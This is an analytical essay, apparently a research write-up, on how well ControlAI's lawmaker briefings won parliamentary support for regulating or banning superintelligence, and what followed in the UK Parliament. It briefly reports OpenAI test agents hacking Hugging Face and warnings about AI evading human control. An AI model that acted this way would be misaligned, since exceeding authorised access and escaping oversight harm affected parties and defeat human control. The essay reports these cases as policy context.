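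By then, more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's statement. Dividing 40 by 135 would not give a true success rate. The total probably includes a large group who joined through a single party decision, since Champoux had signed for the Bloc's MPs when ControlAI's list had only 13 entries, and the Bloc won 22 seats in 2025. On the other hand, the Canadian statement asks more of its supporters than the British one, because it calls for an international ban.

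Miotti and colleagues present Canada as the best proof that the method doesn't depend on rare talent, since Buteau, their only staff member there, had no experience in policy. But ControlAI says he had spent more than ten years in AI research and had worked directly with Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts whose names García shows to lawmakers. Bengio also lives in Montreal, and Hinton taught in Toronto for decades, so Canadian lawmakers may take their warnings more seriously. Miotti argues that success in one country helps in the next, because Canadian lawmakers could see that dozens of British ones had already signed. This is plausible, but Canada had so many other advantages that its results can't show how much the British signatures helped.

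Official records confirm that Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, testified before committees of the Canadian House of Commons and Senate. The records do not establish ControlAI's claim that its briefings caused the hearings. AIGS Canada was also working in Ottawa before ControlAI, according to *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, which describes the group as the first in Canadian civil society to do this work.

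In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026, with little more than one full-time employee. Orpheus had shown in 2023 that staff would take such meetings, so the 18 members are the more notable result, though they make up only about one in 30 members of Congress. ControlAI reports the number of US briefings but not the number of endorsements. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence in the US and the UK. The American bill suggests that the idea has some support in Congress, but it doesn't show how much the briefings contributed.

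The work in Germany is at an earlier stage. ControlAI's founder, writing as Andrea (2026), reported in March that the group had one staff member there and had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Germany and Canada combined. Most were probably Canadian, since Miotti and colleagues count 89 in Canada after about half a year. In April the ControlAI page for the German statement named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The page was plainly unfinished, as its text still called on Canada to negotiate the ban.

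By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the four countries, which did not include France. CeSIA, the French group whose member had commented on García's report, was considering the approach in 2025. In March 2026 ControlAI still listed the remaining G7 countries, which include France, as places where it planned to start.

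## How many lawmakers endorsed the campaign, and what followed in Parliament

García had briefed just over 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, and one in three of them publicly backed the campaign. That makes about 24 supporters, which is consistent with the count of 16 in February.

The total passed 100 in the week of 11 December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125, which lgonza broke down as 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Growth then seems to have stalled, since Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" at the end of July and ControlAI still gave "over 125" in August.

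ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check most of the total of 125. In May its site listed 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures, not counting a second entry for the MP Kim Johnson. That is five short of the total, but ControlAI may not have added the latest names yet. Some supporters may no longer be lawmakers, because Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May and 25 of the people listed had sat in the old ones.

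### The later success rate

By 2026 ControlAI was reporting a conversion rate of about 48.5%. lgonza explains that this covers only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when their briefing began, so it excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person just before the meeting started.

Briefings at that rate cannot account for all 125 supporters. lgonza reports more than 160 meetings. Suppose that each was with a different lawmaker and that none of them had already signed:

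160 × 0.485 ≈ 78

The other 47 or so must have signed in some other way. If some meetings were repeat visits, the briefings would account for fewer than 78 supporters. lgonza credits constituents' emails with only 5 to 10 signatures, which leaves roughly 40 supporters unexplained. An email from ControlAI or a word from a colleague may have been enough for them, in which case many lawmakers did not need 45 minutes with García.

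The rise from one in three to nearly half looks real. The stricter definition did not produce it, because excluding existing supporters can only lower the rate. Time probably explains some of the increase, since lawmakers whom García met in spring 2025 had only weeks to decide before she published her figure. She may also have become better at briefing. By 2026, a hesitant MP could also see that more than 100 colleagues had signed, and ControlAI expected this common knowledge to encourage others to sign. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

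lgonza also says that the 125 supporters are about 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians, which is too high. The House of Commons has 650 seats. At the time of the count the Scottish Parliament had 129, the Senedd 60 and the Northern Ireland Assembly 90. The House of Lords has no fixed size, but if it had between 750 and 850 members, the total was roughly 1,680 to 1,780, and the supporters were 7.0% to 7.4% of it. To reach 8.9% the total would have to be about 1,400, which is close to the size of the two Westminster chambers alone. The likely mistake is that lgonza counted devolved supporters but left their legislatures out of the total.

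### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The campaign statement calls for binding regulation but not a ban. A Labour MP who signs it is asking the government to keep a promise from the party's own manifesto.

The campaign's supporters have wanted quite different things. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to seek an international prohibition. In the same debate, Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister whose name ControlAI displays prominently, asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, better coordination of global standards and more work on aligning AI with human goals.

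Later that month Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, and immediately added that its proposals included banning the deliberate development of superintelligence. Both statements were true, but a listener could easily have concluded, wrongly, that all of them had endorsed a ban.

### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns, chosen to vary in method, size and political setting, and concluded that its recruitment was at or near the top for speed. The writers, who have ties to ControlAI, let the group comment on a draft. They also chose campaigns that were well known and fairly successful, which makes the comparison harder for ControlAI.

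The table shows the three campaigns easiest to compare with ControlAI's. Zero Hour seeks support for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge called for a referendum on EU membership, and the Big Ask was Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law. The yearly rates are calculated from lgonza's totals, and ControlAI's rate for MPs assumes that half of its 93 Westminster supporters were MPs.

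| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited lawmakers twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it was no faster with MPs, whose votes matter most for a law. Its lead came from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. lgonza counts from December 2024, but ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* dates García's first meetings to September. Counting from then would lower all of ControlAI's rates.

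lgonza's best argument is that the other campaigns had advantages ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, against ControlAI's three. Few MPs had even heard of superintelligence in 2024. On the other hand, the Big Ask's signatures came before an actual law, the Climate Change Act, which ControlAI has yet to match. lgonza also rates ControlAI's request as a demanding one, on a par with Zero Hour's. That seems generous, since Zero Hour asks lawmakers to back a particular bill.

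### Could industry win them back?

One reader of García's report objected that if lawmakers are this easy to persuade, industry can persuade them too. Industry has more opportunities to do so. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI, of which 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total. ControlAI had none at the department and about one across government, though it briefed the Prime Minister's office.

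lgonza replies in effect that ControlAI built its coalition while all this lobbying was going on. That is a fair answer as far as signatures go. A public signature also gives a lawmaker some reason to hold firm, because withdrawing it would be embarrassing. But the companies were talking to the ministers who decide policy. lgonza rightly adds that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove that they had undue influence.

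### The House of Lords in January 2026

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group's work "sparked two debates" in the House of Lords. The debates, on 8 and 29 January 2026, were both Questions for Short Debate, in which one peer puts a question to the government, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies, with no vote. Peers also raised superintelligence on 26 January at oral questions, a brief exchange with a minister that ControlAI's supporters sometimes group with the debates.

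ControlAI clearly helped with the debates. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax opened the first by thanking the group for its support in preparing his speech. Lord Hunt, who opened the second, thanked it too. But it may be an overstatement to say that the group "sparked" the debates. Fairfax told the Lords that he had spoken about the subject two years earlier and had first raised it in his twenties. In his question, he also cited a recent warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control.

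The speeches are better evidence of ControlAI's influence than the thanks, because parts of García's pitch appear in them. Lady Foster explained on 8 January that modern AI systems are "grown" rather than built piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how the systems work, and Clement-Jones quoted it again three weeks later. Several speakers cited the 2023 expert statement. Any one of these could have come from elsewhere, but together they suggest that lawmakers remembered and repeated what ControlAI told them, as García had hoped.

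Nine of the 12 peers who spoke on 8 January before the minister replied were on ControlAI's list by May. The second debate was more contentious, because Hunt had asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard, five of the ten speakers broadly supported a moratorium, and the other five opposed it or doubted that it could work. None of those five was on ControlAI's list in May.

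Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they need huge, visible facilities, and argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about Western companies doing so. Supporters replied by citing the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, which countries had agreed in difficult times. Those treaties show that rivals can agree to ban something dangerous, but not that they could detect a hidden superintelligence project, which was Markham's concern.

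On 26 January, according to Hansard, Clement-Jones asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it had not even published a consultation. On 29 January the minister, Lady Lloyd, said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", meaning where people use the technology rather than where companies develop it. Clement-Jones had already called this approach inadequate, arguing that nobody could regulate the use of a system that had escaped human control. Lloyd declined on both days to speculate about future laws.

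### From speeches to a bill

On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel, who supports the campaign, had drafted it with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives the amendment's definition of superintelligence, which includes the power to "upend international stability". Lady Foster had used almost the same words in the Lords seven weeks earlier.

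The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. In July Sobel called on the House of Lords to take it forward in the autumn, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted it.

He introduced a much more ambitious bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Out-Law reports that ControlAI drafted it. The group's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage UK security because it was able to neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police.

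Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research, in which AI systems largely direct the work of improving AI without a person approving each stage. Leading companies already use AI to build their next models, so this provision could affect them long before anyone built a superintelligence.

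Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They also asked him to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This group was different from the 70 or so lawmakers García had briefed by May 2025, nearly a third of whom sat in devolved legislatures.

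The letter is the best evidence of how many lawmakers would go beyond the campaign statement. Its 70 signatories equal about three-quarters of the 93 supporters at Westminster in May. The share of supporters who signed is probably somewhat lower, because some signatories, such as the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, were not on ControlAI's list that month. Even so, most of the supporters at Westminster seem to have been willing to back a ban when asked.

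### The government's answer

The government refused to support the bill, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Without the government's help, the bill had little chance of passing, because Parliament gives backbenchers' bills so little time that very few become law.

The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its general principles, was due on 13 November. It probably wasn't debated that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for the UK to lead international cooperation through the G20. Backbench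 debates like his can put pressure on ministers but cannot make law.

The official policy on regulation hardly changed between January and September. When Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about superintelligence, it repeated on 28 September that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It described cooperation on research and testing but mentioned no talks on limiting superintelligence. Five days earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had been more open in a letter to a committee chair, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

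Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. The first three are close to what ControlAI's supporters want from regulation. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation, and they do not include a ban.

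### Other explanations

ControlAI was one of several influences on the government in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute also reported incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs in September about these incidents and the government's response. Sobel also opened his July PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, with the Hugging Face attack before announcing his bill.

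The Lords debates and the shutdown amendment came months before the attack, so it cannot explain them. ControlAI also had the idea of a bill before the attack. In May its website already offered MPs a draft to introduce, though it described the draft as a bill to regulate advanced AI and did not mention a ban. The attack may well have made Sobel's proposal easier to support, and it gave ministers a reason to act that was unrelated to García's briefings. It does not seem to have won the campaign statement many new supporters, since the published total was still "over 125" in August.

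Burnham credited other sources. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He had also spoken to other leaders and to AI companies, including Anthropic, and said that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. So the companies' access to government, which lgonza presents as an obstacle for ControlAI, may have helped its cause. ControlAI's briefing of the Prime Minister's office could also have played a part, but the public evidence that ControlAI influenced the speeches, the amendment and the bill is much stronger than the evidence that it influenced the government's actions.
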